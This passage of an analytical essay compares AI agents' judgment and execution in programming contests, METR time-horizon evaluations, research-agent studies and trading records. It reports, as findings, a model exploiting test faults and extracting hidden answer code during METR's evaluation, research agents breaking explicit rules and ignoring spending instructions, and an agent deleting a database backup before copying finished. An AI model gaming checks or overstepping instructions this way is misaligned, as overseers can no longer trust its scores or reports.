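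Agents probably won early in part because they quickly collected the easy improvements, while people won later in part through judgment, learning from failures and eventually finding a better approach. The time budgets complicate this explanation.

An expert who spends the first two hours reading the code and planning has little to show at that point, so the agents' early lead is weak evidence of who was choosing better. The 32-hour figure is a total across separate attempts, from which METR took the best result. People had four eight-hour sessions, often by experts with different backgrounds, while agents had many shorter runs of the same model. Some of the experts' lead may come from this variety, since four people may try different ideas where runs of one model keep repeating the same one. The eight-hour comparison is cleaner on the human side because it describes a single session, and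 there the experts' lead was small.

One of the agents wrote a faster routine for the graphics chip than any of the experts did, so working speed didn't explain everything the agents achieved.

### One person ahead of the machine in 2025

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites the world's best competitors to its World Tour Finals each year. The finals have two divisions. Contestants in the algorithm division must find efficient, exact solutions to mathematical problems. Those in the heuristic division get one optimisation problem with no known best answer and try to score as highly as they can.

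OpenAI entered a model in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, which it also sponsored. Contestants had to guide a fleet of robots across a grid, placing barriers to keep the number of moves low. The contest lasted ten hours, with at least five minutes between submissions (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*). The model ran without human help and led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he won by about 9.5%.

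ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025) reports that Dębiak estimated he had slept ten hours in the previous three days, so stamina should have favoured the model. The same article says that Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests and wrote the problem, thought the model was faster at raw optimisation but less creative than humans.

Iwata knew the problem thoroughly, and his comment fits the inference from RE-Bench. Still, this was only one problem, and the model beat all but one of the 12 human finalists, who are among the best in the world at this kind of task. It seems more likely that the model's choice of approach was already decent than that execution alone took it that far.

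### An agent that found its idea by trying things

Five months later, in December 2025, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people. The agent's logs are public. Contestants had four hours to plan investments in machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up the hierarchy.

The agent called two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, a total of 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute. It generated several programs at once, summarised their results, and used the summaries to write the next batch. In total, this cost about $1,300.

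Its final program built a plan *greedily*, taking whichever step looked best at each point. The program then improved the plan by *simulated annealing*, a method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. The organisers had expected roughly this approach. Unusually, some of the random changes rebuilt large sections of the plan.

Iwata thought the central decision in this problem was strategic, namely which lines of machines to invest in. A program that makes only small changes tends to get stuck with its first strategy. The organisers expected contestants to compare many overall strategies roughly and then refine the promising ones. The agent's large rearrangements let it switch strategies while refining, which Iwata thought went beyond the intended solution. The human runner-up had a similar idea.

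Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had predicted that language models would do badly because a good greedy method needed insight from careful experiments. After reading the logs, Nochide found that the agent never had those insights and that people did better on the greedy part. The agent made up for this by running an enormous number of trials in promising directions, and it came across a form of annealing that Nochide had not anticipated.

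It's hard to say whether the agent won by better ideas or by more trials, because its best idea seems to have come out of the trials. Its judgment can't be assessed separately, since with a tenth of the calls it might never have found the idea, or might have found it in the first half hour. Sakana AI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know which parts of the design mattered most. It could find out fairly cheaply by rerunning the agent on the same problem with 50, 500 and 5,000 calls.

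According to Iwata, in earlier contests the agent had usually chosen approaches that the organisers expected and ranked highly by implementing them extremely well, especially in short contests. Despite the win, its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active contestants. This record suggests that the agent executed unusually well but had ordinary judgment, and that the December contest was an exception.

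### The 2026 finals

In 2026, AtCoder's organisers chose a heuristic problem designed to help people succeed, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guesses that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stresses that this is hard to predict.

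Dębiak's guess expresses the lead in working time. If people could have caught up with a few more days of work, the system's advantage was at least partly speed. A lead that people could never close would suggest that the system had found something beyond them. But people might need those extra days to find an idea that the system had found early in the contest.

The rules did little to limit how many candidate programs an agent could try before choosing one. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* again required five minutes between submissions, but contestants could run programs privately in the meantime. The final ranking used fresh test cases and only the last submission, so nobody could win by submitting many programs and hoping that one scored well by luck. The contest also lasted two days, with submissions closed from 22:00 to 08:00, and a system that kept working overnight would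 have gained ten hours on anyone who slept.

The algorithm division is stronger evidence of good ideas. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter it in 2025. In 2026 the system solved all five problems, and no human finalist solved more than three. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the points available:

| Problem | Points | Solved by OpenAI's system | Solved by any human finalist |
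|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1,500 | Yes | No |
| D | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 2,500 | Yes | No |

The system scored 8,300 and the human runner-up 4,300, which is exactly A, B and D.

In commentary quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Dębiak describes AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems as heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Fast coding therefore helps less than usual. OpenAI's system solved A, B and C within an hour but was still stuck on D and E after two hours and several failed attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Dębiak noted that AI used to find a solution quickly or not at all, and that this was no longer true. In RE-Bench, by contrast, agents gained most of their advantage early.

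Wrong attempts barely hurt the system's result. Each one adds five minutes to a time penalty, but the penalty only breaks ties on points, so it doesn't matter with a 4,000-point lead. The people competed under the same rule, though, and a few failed submissions can't explain how anyone finds an algorithm that is both correct and fast enough to solve the problem.

The larger unknown is how much the system tried in private. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that lets the model use more computation during the contest. Minaiev didn't say how much computation it used, or how many lines of reasoning ran in parallel. Under the convention that searching before committing to an answer counts as judgment, the system showed excellent judgment about algorithms. The contest didn't test whether the model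 would do as well with one line of reasoning and an ordinary amount of computation.

Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports the gains from training and repeated attempts separately. On the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a small model scored 130 points. Specialised training raised this to 291, and a procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined solutions raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The repeated attempts therefore added slightly more than the training did, at least in that order, but without the training the model might have had few solutions worth refining.

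A larger system then attempted the 2026 Olympiad problems under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best student scored 498.27. Two years earlier, o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach a gold-medal score.

### CodeClash and learning from defeat

Most contests reward a good answer to a fixed problem. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether agents can keep improving a program against an opponent who is improving too. Its six arenas include poker, tank combat and Core War, in which small programs compete to disable one another in shared memory.

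In each round, both agents first edit their code, taking at most 30 actions each. Then the two programs play each other, usually 1,000 times, and whichever wins more games wins the round. The agents receive detailed logs of the games before the next round. They remember nothing else from earlier rounds unless they wrote it down in their files.

Yang and colleagues ran every pairing of eight models ten times in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each. They then had GPT-5 read the record of each agent's actions and judge, for every round, whether anything the agent had seen justified its edits, whether it made unfounded claims about why it lost, and whether it tested its changes. Three of the researchers checked 100 records by hand, and their majority answer agreed with GPT-5's 88% to 94% of the time.

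The agents were poor at diagnosing their losses. They often read the first few lines of one log, which did not show how the game ended, and then stated a cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall winner, made such unfounded claims in more than 17% of rounds on average and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid. Each model outside the Claude Sonnet family made edits unsupported by its findings in more than 65% of rounds.

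They were much better at basic operation of the computer. At least 84% of every model's commands worked, and after a failed command the next one succeeded more than 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues also gave three of the models richer editing and search tools for contests against human-written programs, and the models' final positions changed by two places at most. This small component swap suggests that clumsy tools weren't holding the agents back.

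So far this looks like a clear case of competent execution with weak judgment. The comparison between the top three models makes it less clear:

| Model | Rating | Rounds with unsupported edits | Rounds with tested changes | Files created per tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | Fewer than half | 56% | More than 30 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | More than 65% | 50% | 21 |
| o3 | 1,343 | Almost 80% | About 20% | Fewer than 5 |

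Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 46 points above o3, so it should beat o3 in about 57% of tournaments. Yet o3 rarely tested anything, and its edits had the least support among the three models. If careful diagnosis mattered a great deal in these arenas, o3 should have done much worse.

o3 may have written good programs from general knowledge, without needing the logs. Or the measure may have missed some of its thinking, because GPT-5 had access to the agent's commands and their output, but not its reasoning, when it judged whether an edit had support. An agent that worked out a better strategy from the rules alone would therefore seem to be guessing.

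The evidence on code decay has the same problem. Most agents kept adding files at a steady rate instead of tidying up. In one BattleSnake tournament, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with 52 files, including 13 whose names started with "analyze" and which mostly did the same job. In a typical tournament, about 18 of the files it created were never used after the round in which it made them. A person would find this code annoying to maintain, but the model with the messiest code came first. Fifteen rounds may be too few for the mess to do much damage.

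Yang and colleagues also found that agents rarely recovered from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a defeat. They take this as a sign that models fail to reconsider their strategies. However, a loss is also evidence that the opponent is strong. A program that never changes, and wins 95% of rounds against half of its opponents and 45% against the other half, would win 70% overall but only 49% after a loss, because most of its losses would come against the stronger half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop was larger than that, so poor adaptation may well be part of the explanation, but some of the drop comes from facing stronger opponents.

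In the most quoted result, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 150 rounds against a fixed program written by a human expert and won none, even though it could study every defeat. Both programs ran at machine speed, so the agent's only execution advantage was in writing code.

Matches against one very strong opponent don't show how agents compare with human programmers in general, so Yang and colleagues also built ladders of human-written programs, 58 for a robot-fighting game and 264 for Core War. An agent starts against the weakest program and moves up when it wins. No model finished either ladder. How far they got is unclear because the researchers treat position 57 out of 58 as the best result in the robot game but also report that the ladder and the main leaderboard broadly agree. The two agree only if position 1 is the strongest human program, in which case the best models beat roughly the weakest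 quarter of the human programs in each game.

These results are for models from 2025. The version of *CodeClash* presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, still covers eight models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has no results for models like those that won the AtCoder finals.

### Why working code lost an auction

Danassis (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, compared programs written by language models with programs that graduate students wrote in 2020, before language models were useful for such work. The students had two to three weeks to write theirs for a course on intelligent agents at EPFL, a Swiss university.

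Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles. An auctioneer offers 50 delivery jobs one at a time, and both companies state the payment they want. The lower bid wins the job and receives that payment. After the auction, each company plans its routes and delivers everything it has won. Its profit is

Σ (*b* − *c*),

where *b* is the winning bid for each job, *c* is the cost of delivering it, and the sum runs over the jobs it won. The company with the higher profit wins the match.

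Bidding is difficult because the cost of a job depends on the company's other jobs. Suppose a delivery costs 100 on its own but only 20 if the van is already making the trip. A company that bids 70 for the first job loses 30 on it. If it then wins two more jobs along the same road at 60 each, it gains 80 on them and ends up 50 ahead. A rival that always asks for 10 more than its current cost would bid 110 each time and win nothing.

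Danassis entered 40 programs by four language models, 12 by students and five simple baselines from the university's laboratory. The models were GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and each wrote two programs for each of five kinds of prompt. There were 12 tournaments across four road maps. In each tournament, every program played every other twice, swapping companies for the second match, for a total of 38,304 matches.

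| Program | Rank out of 57 | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Best student program | 1 | 96.6% |
| Fifth-best student program | 5 | 86.2% |
| Best program by a language model (GPT-5) | 6 | 85.2% |
| Best baseline | 14 | 73.6% |
| Baseline that bids the same average cost for every job | 18 | 68.9% |
| Baseline that bids its own extra cost for each job | 31 | 45.2% |
| Worst program by a language model (R1) | 57 | 5.1% |

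Students took the first five places, and 33 of the 40 programs written by language models ranked below a baseline that makes the same bid for every job.

Ordinary bugs don't explain the results well. The models' first versions had many, such as running out of time or failing to deliver jobs they had won, but Danassis had the models fix these before the tournament and replaced programs that stayed broken. The student programs received no such help. When one crashed, its opponent won, and the ninth-best student program crashed 184 times.

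The baselines show that a program can work perfectly and still lose. One of them calculates the extra cost of each job across its whole fleet and bids that amount. The arithmetic is correct, but a company that charges what a job costs makes hardly any profit on it. Another baseline calculates costs in the same way, but also estimates the opponent's cost and bids the higher of the two. It won 72.0% of its matches, compared with 45.2% for the first, so the better bidding rule added about 27 percentage points.

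The models were weak at planning as well as bidding. In earlier tests without an auction, some of their programs used only one of the available vehicles, and profits ranged from 19% above those of a very basic sample program to 194% below. Three of the four models also made a well-known mistake in a route-finding algorithm despite explicit instructions about it. The tournament result reflects both bad bidding and bad planning, and Danassis didn't measure them separately.

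Chance also played a large part. R1 wrote two programs from the same prompt, and one won 70.9% of its matches while the other won 11.9%. GPT-5's ten programs ranked anywhere from 6th to 47th. A model might have done far better if it could have entered a hundred programs in a practice tournament and kept the best. The students had the advantage in time and attempts. They tested their ideas over several weeks and presumably kept the best, while the models mostly wrote a program and fixed its bugs. The only scores any model received came from a program playing against itself.

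Danassis also selected the student programs. Eight had reached the last rounds of the class's own tournament, and the other four had done well against the baselines, so the comparison is between good students and typical model output. Even so, the weakest of the 12 lost to most of the field, which shows that programs written by people did not always have good strategies.

The result of the last experiment is harder to attribute to a lack of attempts. Danassis gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's code and asked it to improve the code. The new version won about 80% of its matches, down from 96.6%, and came tenth. The model already had an excellent strategy and only needed to leave it alone, or to test its changes against the original before keeping them. It did neither, which shows poor judgment, although this was a single attempt by one model.

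### Preparation, knowledge and short-lived verdicts

Contest rules usually apply only once the clock starts, and much of the judgment may already have been exercised by then. ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a website, put no restrictions on AI in 2026. whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers included far more components in the problem than in earlier years because they expected AI to cope with them.

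The winner of ISUCON2026 let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run by itself for the full eight hours. But laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, reports that the winner had spent more than three months building the set-up and testing it on past problems. The set-up included a tool that used the score history and the time left to decide when the agent should stop. Agents often decide badly when to stop, and here a person had chosen the method in advance. The winning score therefore doesn't show how well the agent would have chosen without that preparation.

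Knowledge is just as hard to separate out. Ginsburg's team trained its models on 22,000 selected problems, and human finalists have practised for years. An agent that recognises a new problem as similar to an old one may choose the right method at once, even if it has little ability to find a method for an unfamiliar problem. That would still be good judgment in the contest, but it would be less useful to a company with a problem that nobody has solved before.

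These conclusions also go out of date quickly. Sakana AI's agent ranked 21st of about 1,000 people in a contest in May 2025 and won another that December. Dębiak beat OpenAI's model in 2025, but a year later no finalist came close to doing so. Minaiev thought OpenAI's models from six months earlier could not have solved most of the 2026 algorithm problems. In METR's 2026 tests, newer models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, so RE-Bench's ranking applies to older models.

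Agents may not have made the same progress in CodeClash and the delivery tournament, because success at a fixed problem with a clear score doesn't guarantee success against an opponent who adapts. The existing results from both contests don't show how current agents would perform. Danassis has released the delivery benchmark's code, so anyone can test a 2026 model against the same student programs that won in 2025.

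## Expert assessment of work that has no automatic score

A contestant in an AtCoder heuristic contest can check the score, change the program and check again. Much of the work people want from agents, such as choosing a research question or judging an argument, offers no such feedback. The agent has to decide what a good result would be, whether it has produced one, and therefore when to stop.

An evaluator can test an agent's judgment by taking a task that has a score and hiding the score from the agent. If the agent repaired 80% of faulty programs when it could see the test results and 50% when it couldn't, the evaluator would know how heavily it relied on them. Where no score exists, experts have to read what the agent produced. Experts are slower and more expensive than automatic tests, and they disagree with one another, so studies that rely on them tend to be small.

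### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of progress relies mainly on automatic scores. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, averages their successful times, and runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve of the form

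P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

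The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

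A long horizon is evidence of some judgment, because debugging a complicated system for many hours involves choosing what to investigate and when to give up on a theory. However, METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, so the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth doing or what counts as success.

Even these scores sometimes need human judgment. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon was about 11 hours if these runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. The model was very capable at pursuing a high score, so the result depended mostly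 on whether the evaluators accepted its methods.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review of the same code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. For each task, METR gave it a working development environment and the version of the code that the original human developer had started from. The agent's code passed the developers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the projects to use. Reviewers found too few new tests, missing documentation and poor formatting, among other faults. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

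The agent therefore saved a fair amount of work even when its result was unacceptable. The sample was also tiny, with only about seven attempts passing the tests. If reviewers would accept a third of such code in the long run, they would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all seven.

*SWE-bench* tasks have given a similar result on a larger scale. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests, citing code quality and violations of project conventions. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so evaluators can't attribute the whole 50% to the agents without knowing how often the same maintainers, blind to authorship, reject human-written changes.

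It isn't obvious how much of this is weak judgment. Inconsistent formatting may just be careless execution. An agent that stops as soon as the tests pass, without asking whether anyone could maintain the code, has chosen a poor standard for finished work, but it may be doing what it thinks the user asked for. Evaluators could give the agent the project's review checklist and have it redo the task. If it then produced acceptable code, its problem would have been working out the standard, and if it still failed, it would have trouble meeting the standard even when told what it was.

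### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

The November update also included tasks that rely much more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

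METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet according to the same summary, newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a competent design might still measure something METR has no need to know. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the progress over the year seems real. Most likely, the best designs now barely meet a minimum standard, but METR has not yet received one it wants to use.

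The strength of "not one" as evidence depends on how many designs the staff read. If they read five, a model that produces a useful design 45% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of producing none. If they read 50, a model with a success rate of about 6% would have had the same chance.

Grading arguments is a purer test of judgment than designing an evaluation, because the agent has almost nothing to carry out once it has formed an opinion. The models did worse at it than people, which is good evidence of a weakness. However, the standard for a good philosophical argument presumably has to come from human opinions, and these vary. If two experts' marks correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent, even a flawless judge would correlate at only about √0.6, or 0.77, with either expert, so a model at 0.7 would be doing nearly as well as anyone could. But people beat the models on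 METR's task, so the models evidently had room to improve.

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Given the model's excellent software work, it is hard to blame these choices on a general lack of ability. However, the evidence of poor research choices comes from a single task, and METR also noticed that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions.

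Expert assessment remains a small part of the evidence about new models. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR ran only a few evaluations itself. These included Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and a test of conceptual argument. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

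### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

Another approach is to measure how agents do on the work researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

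These rates imply that the agents' horizon on internal work, at 50% success, is no more than about three hours. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks. The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data with horizons extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the internal horizons of OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long as those of Google's agents. Naam concludes that benchmarks select for tidy tasks and that real research is far messier.

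Messiness is a plausible explanation, but differences in how people estimate task length could account for part of the gap. METR's times come from people who are new to the project, while researchers at OpenAI probably estimate how long a task would take someone who already knows the code. If a newcomer needs five times as long, a task that OpenAI researchers put at three hours would count as 15 hours at METR.

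Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible. Researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work, and Naam discusses this objection. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible and the agent follows METR's curve with β = 1 on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.8/0.85 = 0.94). It reaches that rate at *t* = *h*/16 instead of *h*/4, so the 80% horizon becomes four times shorter, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. Impossible tasks could therefore help explain why the gap is so much wider at 80% than at 50%, without any weakness in the agent.

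OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October. The rise in success overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at, and understates it if they came to trust agents with harder ones.

The breakdown by type of work doesn't fit a simple split between judgment and execution. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring requires an agent to decide what looks wrong, whereas people can test whether serving code is correct and fast. But if most training runs go smoothly, an agent could do well at monitoring by rarely raising an alarm, and serving code may require detailed knowledge of OpenAI's systems. The low success rates show that agents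 often need help with real research, but they don't show whether that help consists of better decisions, missing facts or corrected mistakes.

### Six days to answer a research question

Finding where research goes wrong requires reading the work closely and looking at how the agent produced it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026) used a method called *shadow evaluation* to do this. An agent received the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and the paper's authors graded the result as conference reviewers. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

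The researchers did this for two papers, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to Anthropic's models, further credit for running experiments, and web access.

| What the original authors graded | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
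| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall grades were clear rejections, even though the agents had completed all the engineering without human help.

The agents understood the questions, and their first ideas were reasonable and much like the directions the original authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and treated the failures as findings. A test on a small dataset can easily miss a real effect, so these negative results were weak grounds for abandoning an idea. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project, and neither changed its approach fundamentally after that.

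Both agents also stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check their spending and had instructions to use what remained. Their own AI reviewers had never recommended accepting the papers, across dozens of rounds of revision, and had raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Because they had usable information about their weaknesses and the money to act on it, poor judgment is a better explanation than a shortage of feedback.

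The agents also broke explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to request reviews and how long the paper could be. These violations may reflect poor execution more than poor judgment, because an agent can choose a good plan and then lose track of an instruction. The researchers repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so these are probably not specific to one model or its software.

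Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. A fairer test could mix the agents' papers with attempts by people who were new to the question and had the same six days, without telling the graders which was which. That would also show how much of the failure comes from the short deadline. The original research took months, and many good researchers might not produce a publishable paper in under a week.

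Blind review by a conference removes one of these biases but adds a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted, so one acceptance is weak evidence that an agent reliably does good research.

### Labelling what went wrong

Experts need a long time to read a six-day project closely. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to label errors in many shorter runs. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 variants and Claude models.

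They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for less than $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent first clicks the wrong button 42 times. The researchers then made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, to see how an agent's errors changed.

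A run could receive more than one of seven labels:

- The agent failed to notice or cope with a change in its surroundings.
- It misunderstood an instruction, or the instruction was unclear.
- It made a false assumption.
- It chose a bad plan or put actions in the wrong order.
- Earlier mistakes accumulated.
- Its memory could not hold what it needed.
- It forgot a requirement that it had known earlier.

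Planning and memory errors came to dominate as tasks grew longer. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control during a task, as well as better underlying models.

Planning errors can dominate long tasks even if the agent plans no worse on them, because a longer task offers more chances to plan badly. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a planning error at each decision and a 5% chance of misreading the instructions at the start. On a task with five decisions, the chance of at least one planning error is about 10%, twice the chance of a misreading. With 50 decisions, it is 64%, nearly 13 times the chance of a misreading. Evaluators would need the rate of planning errors per decision to tell whether the agent's judgment gets worse on longer tasks.

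The planning label also includes some errors that look more like slips. In one example, an agent looking for the highest-rated answer on a website forgot to change the sorting from "New" to "Top". The same label covers an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, which is a much clearer case of a dangerous plan. A count that combines the two kinds of error can't show how many failures came from weak judgment.

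Wang and colleagues checked the labels on 40 runs using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is how often two graders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. κ was 0.61 between human graders and 0.84 between the language model and the human labels.

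The model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, which a consistent grader can do if the human graders make independent mistakes, as with the marks for philosophical arguments. By that reasoning, though, a human–human figure of 0.61 would allow even a flawless grader to reach only about 0.78 with a single person, and this estimate is rough because the formula is meant for correlations, not κ. The graders may have settled on the human labels together, which would leave fewer individual mistakes in them. With only 40 runs, chance could also have raised the model's agreement. The model's labels are a promising substitute for human ones, but close agreement with people doesn't resolve their disagreements with one another.

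### When the agent lacks information

Errors in the instructions can easily be mistaken for errors of judgment. In one HORIZON example, someone asks an agent for a list of "churned users" (customers who have left) without defining the term. The agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the organisation uses a different definition. An employee who knew the company would have got this right without having better judgment than the agent.

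The agent may still have made a poor choice, because it could have looked for the definition or asked. To separate these possibilities, an evaluator could run the task with the original instruction, with the definition included, and with the definition available only if the agent asks. An agent that succeeds when given the definition but never asks for it can do the work but fails to notice what it doesn't know. An agent that fails in all three cases has some other problem. If the agent asks and then succeeds, the original failure is better evidence of a flaw in the test than of a flaw in the agent.

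The same method would help with OpenAI's research tasks, where agents may lack knowledge that researchers take for granted. In its study of code review, METR was confident that the agent could complete the tasks without access to developers' private emails or messages. Missing context is an even less convincing explanation for the unspent money in the two research case studies, because the agents had been told to spend it.

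## Trading records with and without a speed advantage

A trading account's balance automatically measures whether it made money, but it combines the effects of the trader's choices, reaction speed, fees and luck. Investors who pay a manager for skill want to know which of these produced the result, and finance has several ways to separate them.

### Paper trades and real trades

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, compares a real portfolio with an imaginary "paper" one. In the paper portfolio, every trade happens in full, at the price when the manager decided on it, and at no cost. The *implementation shortfall* is the paper portfolio's gain minus the real portfolio's gain.

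Suppose a manager decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each. The price rises while the order is going through, so the manager gets only 800 shares, at an average of $50.20, and pays $20 in fees. The price then reaches $51. The decision was worth $1,000, which is the paper portfolio's gain, but the real portfolio gained only $620. Execution lost the other $380, more than a third of the decision's value: $160 to the higher purchase price, $200 to the 200 shares the manager never got, and $20 to fees.

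This measure needs an adjustment for traders who profit from speed. Suppose a share jumps from $100.00 to $100.02 on one exchange, and a fast program buys it at the old price on another exchange before the seller can react. The paper trade and the real trade both gain two cents, so the shortfall is zero and the whole profit appears to come from the decision. A slower trader who made the same decision would have paid $100.02 and gained nothing. To isolate the value of speed, an analyst has to price each decision at what a trader with an ordinary delay would have paid.

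Imagine an account that gains 2% in a year, split in this way:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Choices, priced after an ordinary delay | −3% |
| Reacting before other traders | +6% |
| Fees | −1% |
| Total | +2% |

If a rival becomes faster and the 6% disappears, the same choices lose 4%, and an owner who looked only at the total would have had no warning.

Like a component swap, this calculation changes only the execution, so the 4% loss is a forecast for a trader who doesn't adapt. A real trader might respond to losing the speed advantage by trading less, which would save some fees, or by stopping altogether.

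### What being first is worth

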